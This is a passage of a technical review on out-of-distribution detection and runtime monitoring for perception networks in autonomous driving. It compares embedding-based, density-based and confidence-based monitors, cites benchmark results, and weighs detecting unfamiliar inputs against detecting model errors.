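No box, distance or density can separate images whose embeddings are the same. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of familiar images correctly, but a distance computed on its embeddings barely detected dogs. When they plotted the two directions in which the embeddings varied most, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Dogs share the fur and ears that are probably enough to tell a cat from a truck.

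The dark crop from the first section could have the same problem. If the daytime classifier finds pedestrians by their outlines, and the pale shape at the edge of the headlights has hardly any outline, the crop's embedding may lie among those of empty road. A map would then place the crop in a well-tested region with a low failure rate, even though the classifier would miss the person.

Collapse is sometimes harmless, though. If the training images contained no wheelchair users but the classifier gives them the same embeddings as other pedestrians, it will label them correctly. A monitor on the classifier's own embedding would accept these crops, while a monitor on a foundation model might reject them unnecessarily.

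### The familiarity hypothesis

New objects often change the embedding, but the network may not be responding to what is new about them. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors based on a classifier's logits work by detecting the absence of familiar features. On this view, a kangaroo stands out because it only weakly activates the features the network has learned, and no part of the embedding represents its tail or pouch.

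Consider a simplified embedding with three coordinates, which respond to human legs, human heads and road surface. The values are invented:

| Crop | Legs | Head | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Kangaroo | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The kangaroo activates the network's pedestrian features, such as legs and heads, only weakly. If the classifier had to choose between pedestrians and cyclists, these weak responses would be a useful warning. But a pedestrian classifier also has a "no pedestrian" class, for which weak responses are normal, so they give much less reason to reject the crop.

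*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (a 2024 paper on recognising unknown classes) reports two experiments consistent with the hypothesis. In the first, a network trained on handwritten digits detected noise more easily than characters from other alphabets. This is weak evidence, because noise has fewer familiar features but is also more novel. In the second, more informative experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar photographs more easily when they were cropped than when they were shrunk to fit. A crop shows less of the photograph, so it should contain fewer new things, but it also breaks up the overall structure that the network might find familiar. However, cropping also changes the apparent size of objects, which could explain part of the difference.

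If the hypothesis is right, familiar objects can cause a detector to miss an unfamiliar one in the same image. A street scene with cars, buildings and lane markings produces all the usual responses, even if there is a mattress on the road. Foundation models have the same limitation, although they have learned many more features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors consistently miss anomalies whose new features a pretrained encoder doesn't capture well. It proposes treating whatever the familiar features don't explain as evidence of novelty, and finds that this reduces missed anomalies.

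### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot reliably detect unfamiliar ones, however its score is adjusted. They base their argument for embeddings on two kinds of error, which they measured separately.

The first comes from missing information. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and tried to separate ImageNet embeddings from those of three unfamiliar collections: new kinds of object, textures, and plants and animals. For each collection, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled examples from both ImageNet and the collection. Even with these examples, which a real monitor would not have, the oracle confused some images in the harder collections. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences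 that a linear one misses.

The second kind of error comes from irrelevant information, because Mahalanobis distance counts deviations in every direction, including many unrelated to whether an image is new. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, using the directions that worked best for new kinds of object made textures, plants and animals harder to detect. Engineers who don't know what will appear on the road therefore can't choose the right directions in advance.

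Larger foundation models reduce the oracle's error only slowly. With the largest version of DINOv2, that error was still above 5% on new kinds of object. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle on every model, mostly because of irrelevant directions in the embedding.

#### Density and the usual remedies

Li and colleagues also object to density models, even perfect ones, because the density p(x) measures only how common an image is among familiar images. The odds that the image is unfamiliar also depend on how common it is among unfamiliar ones, and are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x).

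In their one-dimensional example, familiar data are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar data with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rejects values far from 0 on either side, even though values far below 0 are almost certainly familiar, and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, ranks larger values as less familiar and gets 0.92. With real embeddings from a ResNet-50, they similarly found that a Gaussian mixture detected unfamiliar images better as they made it fit the familiar data worse.

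They also tested several popular remedies. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class helped only with objects similar to the examples in that class. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

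Another remedy uses the disagreement between plausible versions of a model, called epistemic uncertainty. As the familiar dataset grows, fewer versions remain plausible, so the disagreement shrinks. The warning can therefore weaken even though unfamiliar objects still exist.

#### Objections to the critique

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For any score a monitor uses, one can imagine unfamiliar images that all score well. This limit also applies to foundation models, so the practical question is whether their features happen to suit the changes that occur on the road.

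Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Li and colleagues about density. Zhang's group attributes the failures of deep generative models to poor density estimates, which suggests that better estimates would help. The results for Mahalanobis distance support both sides. Müller and Hein's normalization made embeddings fit the method's assumptions better and usually improved detection, but Li's Gaussian mixture detected better when its fit got worse.

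A carmaker's goal may also differ from that of Li and colleagues, who recommend deciding first whether a model should cope with a change or detect it. Developers train perception models to respond to a street in the same way with and without fog. If they succeed, the model's own embedding will hardly change in fog, which is a good reason not to reject the image. A foundation model that reacts strongly to fog may be better at detecting OOD images but worse at indicating whether the car can continue.

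### Choosing a layer and summarising a scene

Any layer's embedding can be mapped, not only the last. In a simple chain of layers, each layer is computed only from the one before, so information lost at one layer can't return at a later one. Early layers usually keep details such as colour, edges and texture, while late layers mostly keep what helps with the task. A detector that uses an early layer is therefore less likely to miss a new camera or a light haze, but it has to deal with more irrelevant variation, such as the colour of parked cars. Moving from a late layer to an early one reduces Li's first kind of error but increases the second.

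Monitors can combine layers, as Henzinger and colleagues did with boxes in four layers. However, each extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm, lengthens the vector, and makes its density harder to estimate.

For a whole street scene, engineers must also decide how to turn many local features into one vector. The usual method is pooling, such as averaging the features of all the small patches into which the network divides the image. Suppose that a camera image is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, which makes 8,192 patches. A box on the road covers 64 by 64 pixels, or 16 patches. If it changes a feature by 10 units in each of those patches, the average changes by

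16 × 10 / 8,192 ≈ 0.02.

Haze that changes the same feature by only 1 unit everywhere changes the average by 1 unit, about 50 times as much. An averaged embedding can therefore be sensitive to weather but barely change when a small obstacle appears. Some networks compute their summary vector with a learned weighting instead of a plain average, which may give an obstacle more influence but doesn't guarantee it.

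Scoring each patch separately would keep the obstacle detectable but would cause many more false alarms. If each patch independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, 56% of ordinary images would contain at least one. Pooling matters less for the crop-based pedestrian classifier because the object fills most of the crop. But another component has to select the crop first, and it may miss an unfamiliar object.

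### Foundation models on driving images

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared both choices of network on street scenes. Their reference set was the training part of Cityscapes, the collection filmed in German cities, and the Cityscapes validation images served as familiar test images. They used four foundation models:

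- CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions
- DINO, which learned from ImageNet photographs without using the labels
- DINOv2, a successor that learned from a much larger collection
- Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in text, and whose image encoder is a type of network called a Swin Transformer

These came in 19 versions of different sizes and designs. Keser and colleagues tried five familiarity scores with each version: average similarity to all the reference embeddings, similarity to their mean, a one-class support vector machine, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

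Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. They consider the first score too slow for a vehicle because it compares each new image with every reference image. But the calculation can be rearranged. With f for the new embedding and f_i for the reference embeddings,

(1/n) Σ cos(f, f_i) = (f / ‖f‖) · (1/n) Σ (f_i / ‖f_i‖).

The second factor doesn't depend on the new image, so the monitor can store it and needs only one multiplication per coordinate.

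There were 12 sets of unfamiliar images. Two contained new objects. Lost and Found has real hazards, such as cargo, on German roads, and the other set has Cityscapes images into which a generative model inserted objects. Eight had changes in weather, light or the lens. The last two combined new objects with new surroundings.

For comparison, they applied seven existing detectors to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene. The network had a ResNet-50 backbone and was trained on Cityscapes. The nearest-neighbours detector used distances between the network's features, and GradNorm used gradients. The other five, DICE, Energy, Entropy, MaxLogit and ODIN, relied mainly on the network's outputs.

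#### Results

The table shows FPR95, so lower is better. "Mixture" is the Gaussian mixture and "flow" the normalizing flow. SwinB is a Swin Transformer.

| Network and score | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbours | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Segmentation network, GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, mixture | 62% | 75% | 28% | 23% |
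| CLIP ResNet-50, mixture | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |
| ImageNet SwinB, flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Grounding DINO with a flow was clearly the best combination overall. On Lost and Found it accepted 16% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 78% for nearest neighbours on the segmentation network's features. The nearest-neighbour result understates how well the segmentation network's features can work, because GradNorm accepted 43% with the same network and was almost perfect in dense fog and synthetic rain. The other five detectors accepted between 60% and 97% on Lost and Found. Most of these seven detectors were designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image, so a method designed for segmentation might have done better.

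Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.42 on synthetic rain. This is below chance, so rainy images usually scored as more familiar than ordinary Cityscapes images.

Grounding DINO also did well on real images of fog (8% accepted), snow (4%) and night (2%). But it accepted 35% of the real rain images and 36% of those with light synthetic fog. The real rain images may have been much harder to detect than the synthetic ones because they mostly show wet roads after a shower, whereas the synthetic rain puts drops on the lens. A large version of CLIP accepted only 22% of the real rain images, but 67% of those with light synthetic fog.

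These figures are for the best combinations of model and score, which an engineer without unfamiliar images would have struggled to choose. Across all 95 combinations, FPR95 on Lost and Found ranged from 16% to 91%. The flow was the best score for Grounding DINO but the worst for the large CLIP model, whose FPR95 was 37% with a flow and 24% with simple average similarity. For the inserted objects, replacing the flow with average similarity raised Grounding DINO's FPR95 from 2% to 83%.

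Larger models weren't reliably better either. With a flow, the smallest DINOv2 model accepted 52% of dense-fog images and a much larger one accepted 70%. DINOv2 did poorly even though its training images included Cityscapes, so familiarity with the test images doesn't explain the other models' good results.

Grounding DINO's SwinB encoder performed best but was also the slowest. It processed about 16 full-resolution images a second on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 64 for the smallest CLIP network. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or reducing their resolution, although lower resolution could make small obstacles even harder to detect.

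#### What the ImageNet controls add

A foundation model might do well because of its architecture rather than its training. To separate the two, Keser and colleagues also tested networks that had the same architectures but were trained only on ImageNet.

Broader training helped detect new objects. With SwinB and a flow, Grounding DINO accepted 16% of Lost and Found images, while its ImageNet counterpart accepted 44%. For inserted objects, the rates were 2% and 53%. CLIP's ResNet-50 also beat its ImageNet counterpart on both sets.

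For weather, the advantage was less consistent. With a Gaussian mixture, the ImageNet ResNet-50 detected fog and synthetic rain better than CLIP's. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a caption for a street scene often doesn't mention a slight haze, so its training may have discarded that information. Feature collapse can thus occur in a foundation model too, only with different features. (With a flow, the published figures for CLIP's ResNet-50 in dense fog are inconsistent: 53% in the main results and 23% in the supplement.)

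The label "foundation model" is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network. With a flow, an ordinary ImageNet vision transformer accepted 42% of Lost and Found images, and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 46%.

Some of Grounding DINO's success could also come from the choice of layers. Keser and colleagues combined features from the last three layers of its encoder, while the lengths of the other foundation models' vectors suggest that they used only the standard output from those models. Patch size seemed to matter too. With a Gaussian mixture, halving the width of DINO's patches raised the AUROC on Lost and Found from 0.84 to 0.87. All four foundation models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer encoders could change the ranking.

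### A new danger or a new camera?

Some of the near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. On the Indian Driving Dataset, Grounding DINO with SwinB and a flow had an FPR95 of 0, as did CLIP and DINOv2. The Indian images contain unfamiliar vehicles and road layouts, but they also come from a different camera and country. The bonnet of the recording car is visible at the bottom of Cityscapes images, and a monitor could get a perfect score just by detecting that it is missing. Separating the two datasets therefore doesn't show which difference the monitor used, or whether that difference makes the perception model fail.

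The tests that hold more of the scene constant are better evidence. The images of real fog, night, rain and snow come from ACDC, which pairs each one with a clear-weather image of the same place. Keser and colleagues used the clear images as the reference for these tests, so a difference in country can't explain the results. The monitor must be responding to the conditions or to something that accompanies them. The synthetic fog images are altered Cityscapes scenes, so the country and camera don't change there either.

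It is less clear what Grounding DINO detected in the images with inserted objects. The streets and camera are the same, but generative models can leave slight traces in an image. Inserting ordinary cars in the same way would be a control. If the monitor rejected those images too, it would be detecting the editing rather than the new objects. Lost and Found has no such traces, and its conditions are similar to those of Cityscapes, but its streets may differ in ways unrelated to the hazards. The control there would be images of the same streets without the hazards.

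A carmaker could run a similar check before relying on a monitor by driving familiar streets with a second camera that the perception model is known to work with. If the monitor rejects most of those images, it is detecting the change of camera.

#### Filtering images of Indian roads

Keser and colleagues tested whether the familiarity score was related to performance. They ran three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on the Indian images, then kept only the images that Grounding DINO and the flow scored as most familiar. They measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true area of each class by the number in either, then averages the results over the classes.

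| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Performance improved at every step for all three networks, so the score contains some information about risk. But the largest gain, 5.8 points for ResNet-50, required discarding three quarters of the images. This filter also differs from the monitor in the earlier tests. At a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, an FPR95 of 0 means the monitor would reject practically every Indian image. The useful information was in how the score ranked the Indian images, which FPR95 doesn't measure.

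The averages for successive groups also give an estimate of mIoU for each quarter of the images, but only a rough one, because mIoU isn't a simple average over images.

| Quarter of the Indian images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |
| Second | 44.3 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Third | 40.5 | 43.7 | 33.0 |
| Least familiar | 40.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |

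For ResNet-50, results on the least familiar quarter of images were hardly worse than on the third quarter. The score was better at finding images on which the network did relatively well than those on which it did worst. Keser and colleagues didn't compare the score with a filter based on the segmentation network's own confidence, so it isn't clear whether the foundation model was worth the extra computation for this purpose.

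MobileNetV3 did worse on the most familiar quarter of images than ResNet-50 did on the least familiar quarter. The foundation model gave each image the same score for both networks, so a threshold cautious enough for one could be far too permissive for the other.

Engineers can add the missing information by combining the two networks. O'Brien's map requires an embedding and a record of whether the perception model was right, which can come from different networks. A decision tree could divide a foundation model's embedding space according to the perception model's errors on labelled test images. The resulting regions would have different failure rates for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, even though the embeddings were identical. Singla and colleagues similarly used one network's features to describe another's failures.

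## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

When Keser and colleagues discarded the least familiar images of Indian roads, segmentation scores improved on the rest, so unfamiliarity is somewhat related to error. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images needs that relationship to be strong. Otherwise, it will reject images the model would have got right, depriving the vehicle of usable outputs, and accept familiar images the model gets wrong.

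### The case for judging monitors by errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection became popular because researchers assumed that the inputs a network can handle are the same as those its training data cover. But a network can fail on familiar images and succeed on unfamiliar ones. Rejecting an image that the network would have handled correctly reduces the system's availability, meaning its readiness to deliver a correct service.

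Researchers often use a substitute when the real goal is hard to measure, but Guérin and colleagues point out that error detection is easy to measure. Anyone with a labelled test set can run the model, find its errors and count how many the monitor rejected. The edge of the training distribution is much harder to define, and asking people to judge doesn't settle it. For one ImageNet benchmark, two annotators independently decided which images were out-of-distribution, but the images people find difficult aren't necessarily the ones a network gets wrong.

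### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues knew which dataset each image came from, so without building a monitor, they could work out how many of the model's errors one would catch if it rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

Their familiar images were the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three collections of new classes, three altered versions of the familiar images (brighter, blurred and pixelated) and three kinds of adversarial attack. They used both a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of the 27 pairings, for 54 cases.

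On new classes, the perfect detector's median recall of errors was below 0.93, so in at least half of the 18 new-class cases it would have missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The missed errors were all on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision was 1 for new classes, because none of the network's labels is correct for them, but it was considerably lower for the other sets.

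Both results follow from simple arithmetic. If a share q of the images is unfamiliar, and the network's error rates are e_u on unfamiliar images and e_f on familiar ones, a perfect detector has

recall = q e_u / (q e_u + (1 − q) e_f), precision = e_u.

The brightened CIFAR-10 images from the first section show what this means. The network was wrong on 6.3% of the original images. Here is how a perfect detector would do on an equal mix of original and brightened images:

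| Brightening | Error rate on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 19.6% | 76% | 20% |
| Medium | 44.8% | 88% | 45% |
| Strong | 62.1% | 91% | 62% |

The detector identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly in every row, but its usefulness as a safety monitor varies widely. With slight brightening, the model gets four out of five of the rejected inputs right.

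On real roads, a detector of unfamiliar images would usually catch a smaller share of the model's errors than on these benchmarks, because unfamiliar images are rarer. If a perfect detector has a recall of 0.93 on an equal mix of familiar images and new classes, the model gets about 7.5% of the familiar images wrong. If only 1% of the images showed new classes, the same detector would catch 12% of the errors. It would still catch every error on a new kind of object, and some of those errors may be the most dangerous. But a near-perfect AUROC on a benchmark doesn't show that the monitor will catch most of a model's mistakes.

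### Why the best monitor depends on the goal

How well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect substitute for how well it detects errors, and it can rank monitors in the wrong order. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 familiar crops and 500 errors on 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A hypothetical monitor A rejects 900 unfamiliar crops, 450 of them errors, and 50 familiar crops, five of them errors. A second hypothetical monitor, B, rejects 600 unfamiliar crops, 480 of them errors, and 60 familiar crops, 40 of them errors. A is better at separating unfamiliar crops from familiar ones, but B catches 520 of the 550 errors, compared with 455 for A.

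| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar crops caught | 90% | 60% |
| Rejections that were unfamiliar | 95% | 91% |
| Errors caught | 83% | 95% |
| Rejections that were errors | 48% | 79% |

Monitor A is better than B on both measures of OOD detection and worse on both measures of error detection. OOD scoring ignores whether the network classified a crop correctly, so it counts a false alarm when B rejects a familiar crop that the network got wrong, and a success when A rejects an unfamiliar crop that the network got right.

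Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in their 54 cases. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and the class boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, used embeddings. The other four were softmax confidence, the energy score (a smoothed version of the highest logit), and each of these combined with ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the embedding before the network computes the logits. For each goal, they compared every pair of monitors with a statistical test for matched results.

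The methods ranked differently at catching errors than at finding unfamiliar images. The boxes clearly had the highest recall of errors, but did not stand out in the same way for unfamiliar images. One likely reason is that the monitor uses only the boxes of the predicted class, so it can reject a familiar image that the network misclassified. This rejection catches an error, but it counts as a false alarm when the goal is to detect unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the goal was to catch errors.

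The comparison overstates how well every monitor except the boxes would perform in use. The other five need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues set each threshold to the value with the best F1 score on the test data, which engineers couldn't know in advance.

#### Leaving the model's own mistakes out of the boxes

If a monitor is meant to catch errors, it makes little sense to build it from images the model gets wrong. A box drawn around the embeddings has to include the most extreme one, so even a few misclassified images can enlarge it a lot. When Guérin and colleagues plotted four CIFAR-10 classes in two dimensions, the correctly classified images formed compact clusters and the misclassified ones lay far outside them.

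A plot of this kind can distort distances, so they also ran a test in all 54 cases, with a single box per class. Leaving out the misclassified training images raised the average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision still rounded to 0.68, although the statistical test detected a slight fall. The gain in recall was small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 0.2 between cases, but it was consistent and took no extra effort. It also supports the choice of Henzinger and colleagues, who had left such images out on intuition. Even then, the boxes missed 23% of errors, and about a third of their rejections discarded a correct answer.

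### Softmax confidence as a baseline

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as related but separate problems. They used the same score for both, the network's confidence, which is the softmax probability of the predicted class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score as a baseline that was still hard to beat in 2021.

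The score ranked errors below correct answers fairly reliably on three image collections, though less so where the network made more mistakes:

| Test images | Error rate | AUROC for finding errors | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

The last column shows why confidence is more useful as a ranking than as a probability. The CIFAR-10 network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, but its correct answers tended to have higher confidence.

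The score would also be less useful in practice than an AUROC of 0.93 suggests. For the same network, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors was 0.43. That is far above the 0.05 expected by chance, but averaged over the possible thresholds, the network had classified more than half of the rejected images correctly.

The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.95 when the CIFAR-10 network received photographs of scenes and 0.91 when the CIFAR-100 network did, but only 0.85 when the digit classifier received printed letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the familiar images in these tests once as all the test images and once as only the correctly classified ones. The listed chance levels suggest they used only the correctly classified ones. Both CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images, but in the tests against random noise, familiar images made up 49% of the total for CIFAR-10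 and 43% for CIFAR-100. If the tests did leave out the familiar images that the network got wrong, they left out the images on which the goals of detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs conflict.

In 2025, Li and colleagues studied networks' confidence on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Confidence was low, even though the photographs came from the same collection as the training images. Using confidence to separate these photographs from images of new kinds of object gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence therefore failed at OOD detection, but low confidence is reasonable for error prediction here, because a network that recognises both a desk and a keyboard may still choose the one that isn't the label.

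They also found a case in which confidence met neither goal. Networks were as confident about photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary ImageNet images. Every label they gave the textures was wrong, and their confidence scores separated the textures from ImageNet images no better than chance.

### Predicting errors with an embedding map

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their decision-tree map was a better basis for rejecting images than the network's confidence. In each of their 15 combinations of network and new domain, the map rejected every image that fell in a leaf where the network had been wrong about more than half the test images. It accepted images outside the tested regions, on the assumption that the network would be right about them. The baseline rejected the same number of images as the map, choosing those with the lowest confidence.

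They scored the results with F1, this time in its usual sense, with correct predictions as the positive class. Rejecting nothing gives a baseline score, F1₀. Rejecting a group of images improves on it only if the share of errors in the group exceeds 1 − F1₀/2. Across the 15 cases, this threshold ranges from 51% to 63%.

In five of the 15 cases, the map did better than both keeping every prediction and using the confidence baseline. In the other ten, it did worse than the baseline. The baseline never did better than keeping every prediction, which means too few of the predictions it rejected were errors.

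Four of the five successes came from networks that did badly in the new domain. O'Brien and colleagues say that the map won in three of the five cases with a failure rate of at least 15%, but their table lists six such cases, and the map won four:

| Network and new domain | Failure rate | Keep everything | Confidence baseline | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Cityscapes | 24% | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.902 |
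| VGG, ISIC | 21% | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.905 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 22% | 0.879 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| DenseNet, ISIC | 41% | 0.741 | 0.646 | 0.822 |
| AlexNet, CODaN | 20% | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.867 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 15% | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.899 |

The fifth success was DenseNet on JAAD, where the map scored 0.939 and keeping everything scored 0.935.

For DenseNet on the ISIC skin lesions, the map had a large advantage over confidence. It predicted about 12% failures, and each leaf it rejected had a failure rate above 50%, so it can't have rejected more than about 23% of the images. Given the published scores, the network must have been wrong on at least 86% of the images the map rejected. It was wrong on at most 35% of the same number of least confident images. Its error rate across all the images was 41%, so rejecting images at random would have worked better than using confidence.

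The comparison isn't entirely even, because O'Brien's map learned from labelled errors on the internal test set, while the baseline used no labels and had to reject as many images as the map did. The labels didn't always help, though. In the ten cases where the map did worse than keeping every image, about half or fewer of the images it rejected were errors, even though it rejected only leaves where more than half of the test images had been errors. Either those leaves were only just above that limit, or their failure rates didn't carry over to the new domain.

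F1 is also a questionable measure for a vehicle because it gives a discarded correct answer the same weight as an accepted error. If 40% of a monitor's rejections were missed pedestrians and 60% were false alarms, the monitor would lower the score, but many engineers would want it.

#### Why errors in the unknown region escaped

The map can reject an image only if it falls inside a tested region with a high failure rate. For AlexNet, 15% of the CODaN images and 13% of the CIFAR-10 images fell outside every tested region. The map accepted all of these images, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they included most of the network's failures on the two datasets.

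If that is right, then in both cases rejecting only the unknown images would have been better than keeping all of them. On CODaN, the model fails on 20% of images, so more than half of the failures would be at least 10% of all images, or two thirds of the unknown ones. That is above the 55% minimum for rejection to be the better choice there.

Counting every unknown image as a failure would probably have overestimated the failure rate for DenseNet on JAAD. There, 11% of the images were unknown, but the failures that the map predicted in the tested regions already accounted for most of the actual failure rate, so the model probably handled most of the unknown images correctly. Without labels, engineers can't tell whether a model fails on most of the unknown images, and they face the same ambiguity when they predict failure rates.

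### Trading coverage for risk on the road

A monitor for street scenes can reject individual pixels instead of a whole image. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) measured how errors fell as they rejected more pixels. They tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLab v3+ with a MobileNetV2 backbone, and DeepLab v3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone.

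The study calculated a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel from the network's softmax output, a list of 19 class shares, rather than from an embedding. It fitted each class to up to a million correctly classified training pixels, then measured each new pixel's distance to its predicted class. The study is therefore closer to a test of confidence than of embedding geometry, although the same procedure would work with embeddings.

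Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor keeps. Risk is 1 minus the intersection over union on those pixels. Henriksson and colleagues set a hypothetical requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. Each cell below gives the risk when the monitor rejects no pixels, followed by the coverage when it rejects enough to bring the risk down to 15%.

| Images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNetV2 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
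|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 18% / 99.2% | 20% / 98.2% | 19% / 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 27% / 86.2% | 29% / 46.4% | 25% / 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 41% / 0.3% | 47% / 0.01% | 31% / 42.7% |
| Berkeley Deep Drive, USA | 53% / 0.1% | 52% / 0.1% | 43% / 0.6% |
| Berkeley Deep Drive, Israel | 55% / 0.2% | 58% / 0.01% | 43% / 0.1% |

On new streets in Cityscapes, the networks could meet the risk limit by rejecting 1% or 2% of the pixels. On American streets, they could meet it only by rejecting almost every pixel. The best network would have needed a risk limit of 28.6% to keep half of its pixels.

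The distance became less informative as the networks got worse. Its AUROC was 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images, but between 0.61 and 0.73 on American streets. If a new camera or street layout causes a network to give a wrong answer with a typical-looking output, a distance measured on that output can't be used to detect the mistake. On several datasets, PSPNet's risk even rose as the limit on distance became stricter, because the monitor was removing correctly classified pixels faster than misclassified ones.

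Some of the errors may come more from the labels than from the network's vision. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, and Henriksson and colleagues think this hurt the scores more than they expected. Many Berkeley Deep Drive images also come from cameras that don't face straight ahead.

The curves are also optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues spaced 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image and then averaged the results. They acknowledge that a car couldn't do this while driving.

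Coverage counts all pixels equally, even though some matter more for safety. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so 1% is about 21,000. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 150 high fills at most 7,500, so a monitor could reject every pixel of two such pedestrians and still have 99% coverage. The pedestrians would still be there, and Henriksson and colleagues say that a car should respond to rejected pixels by proceeding with caution.

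They classify a whole dataset as in-distribution if some threshold meets the requirement. Similarly, under a definition that Guérin and colleagues consider unambiguous, a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Under either definition, whether a dataset is in-distribution depends on the model. For example, KITTI-360's validation images are in-distribution for PSPNet but OOD for the DeepLab network with MobileNetV2.

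### What a correct answer in unfamiliar conditions is worth

Suppose a car using the daytime classifier from the first section drives for an hour on an unlit country road with no pedestrians. The classifier correctly labels 1,000 dark crops "no pedestrian". If a monitor rejects these crops because they are dark, scoring it by the classifier's errors counts 1,000 false alarms. But the classifier may give the same label to any dark crop, including one that shows a pedestrian.

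The main weakness in the case for scoring by errors is that a correct answer is evidence of safety only if there is some reason to expect the next one to be correct. Test results give that reason within the tested region, but there is none outside it. Dario and colleagues defend rejecting inputs under such conditions as a precaution, and consider many false alarms acceptable because the conditions are rare. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies similar reasoning to a network's internals, and would discard even a confident prediction if the features that normally support it are missing.

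To measure how well a monitor catches errors, developers need labelled examples of the conditions that cause those errors, but they can't collect examples of conditions they haven't thought of. Li and colleagues make this point about driving, where unfamiliar inputs differ each time. A detector can be built from familiar images alone, without such examples, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

Detecting a model's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs doesn't make the problem easier. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) prefers the model scope because its definition is clearer, but accepts that errors are learnable only under the same conditions as OOD inputs. The choice of test examples can also hide the disagreement between the two goals. To represent changes in appearance, the paper uses CIFAR-10 images altered until the classifier failed. This group excludes altered images that the classifier still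 got right, so the test can't measure how often the monitor would reject them.

Unfamiliar inputs can matter even when the model handles them well. Hodge and colleagues want OOD detection to trigger retraining of both the model and the detector, as well as a revision of the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe). If a new type of vehicle becomes common, the engineers responsible for the safety case need to know, even if the classifier hasn't made a mistake yet.

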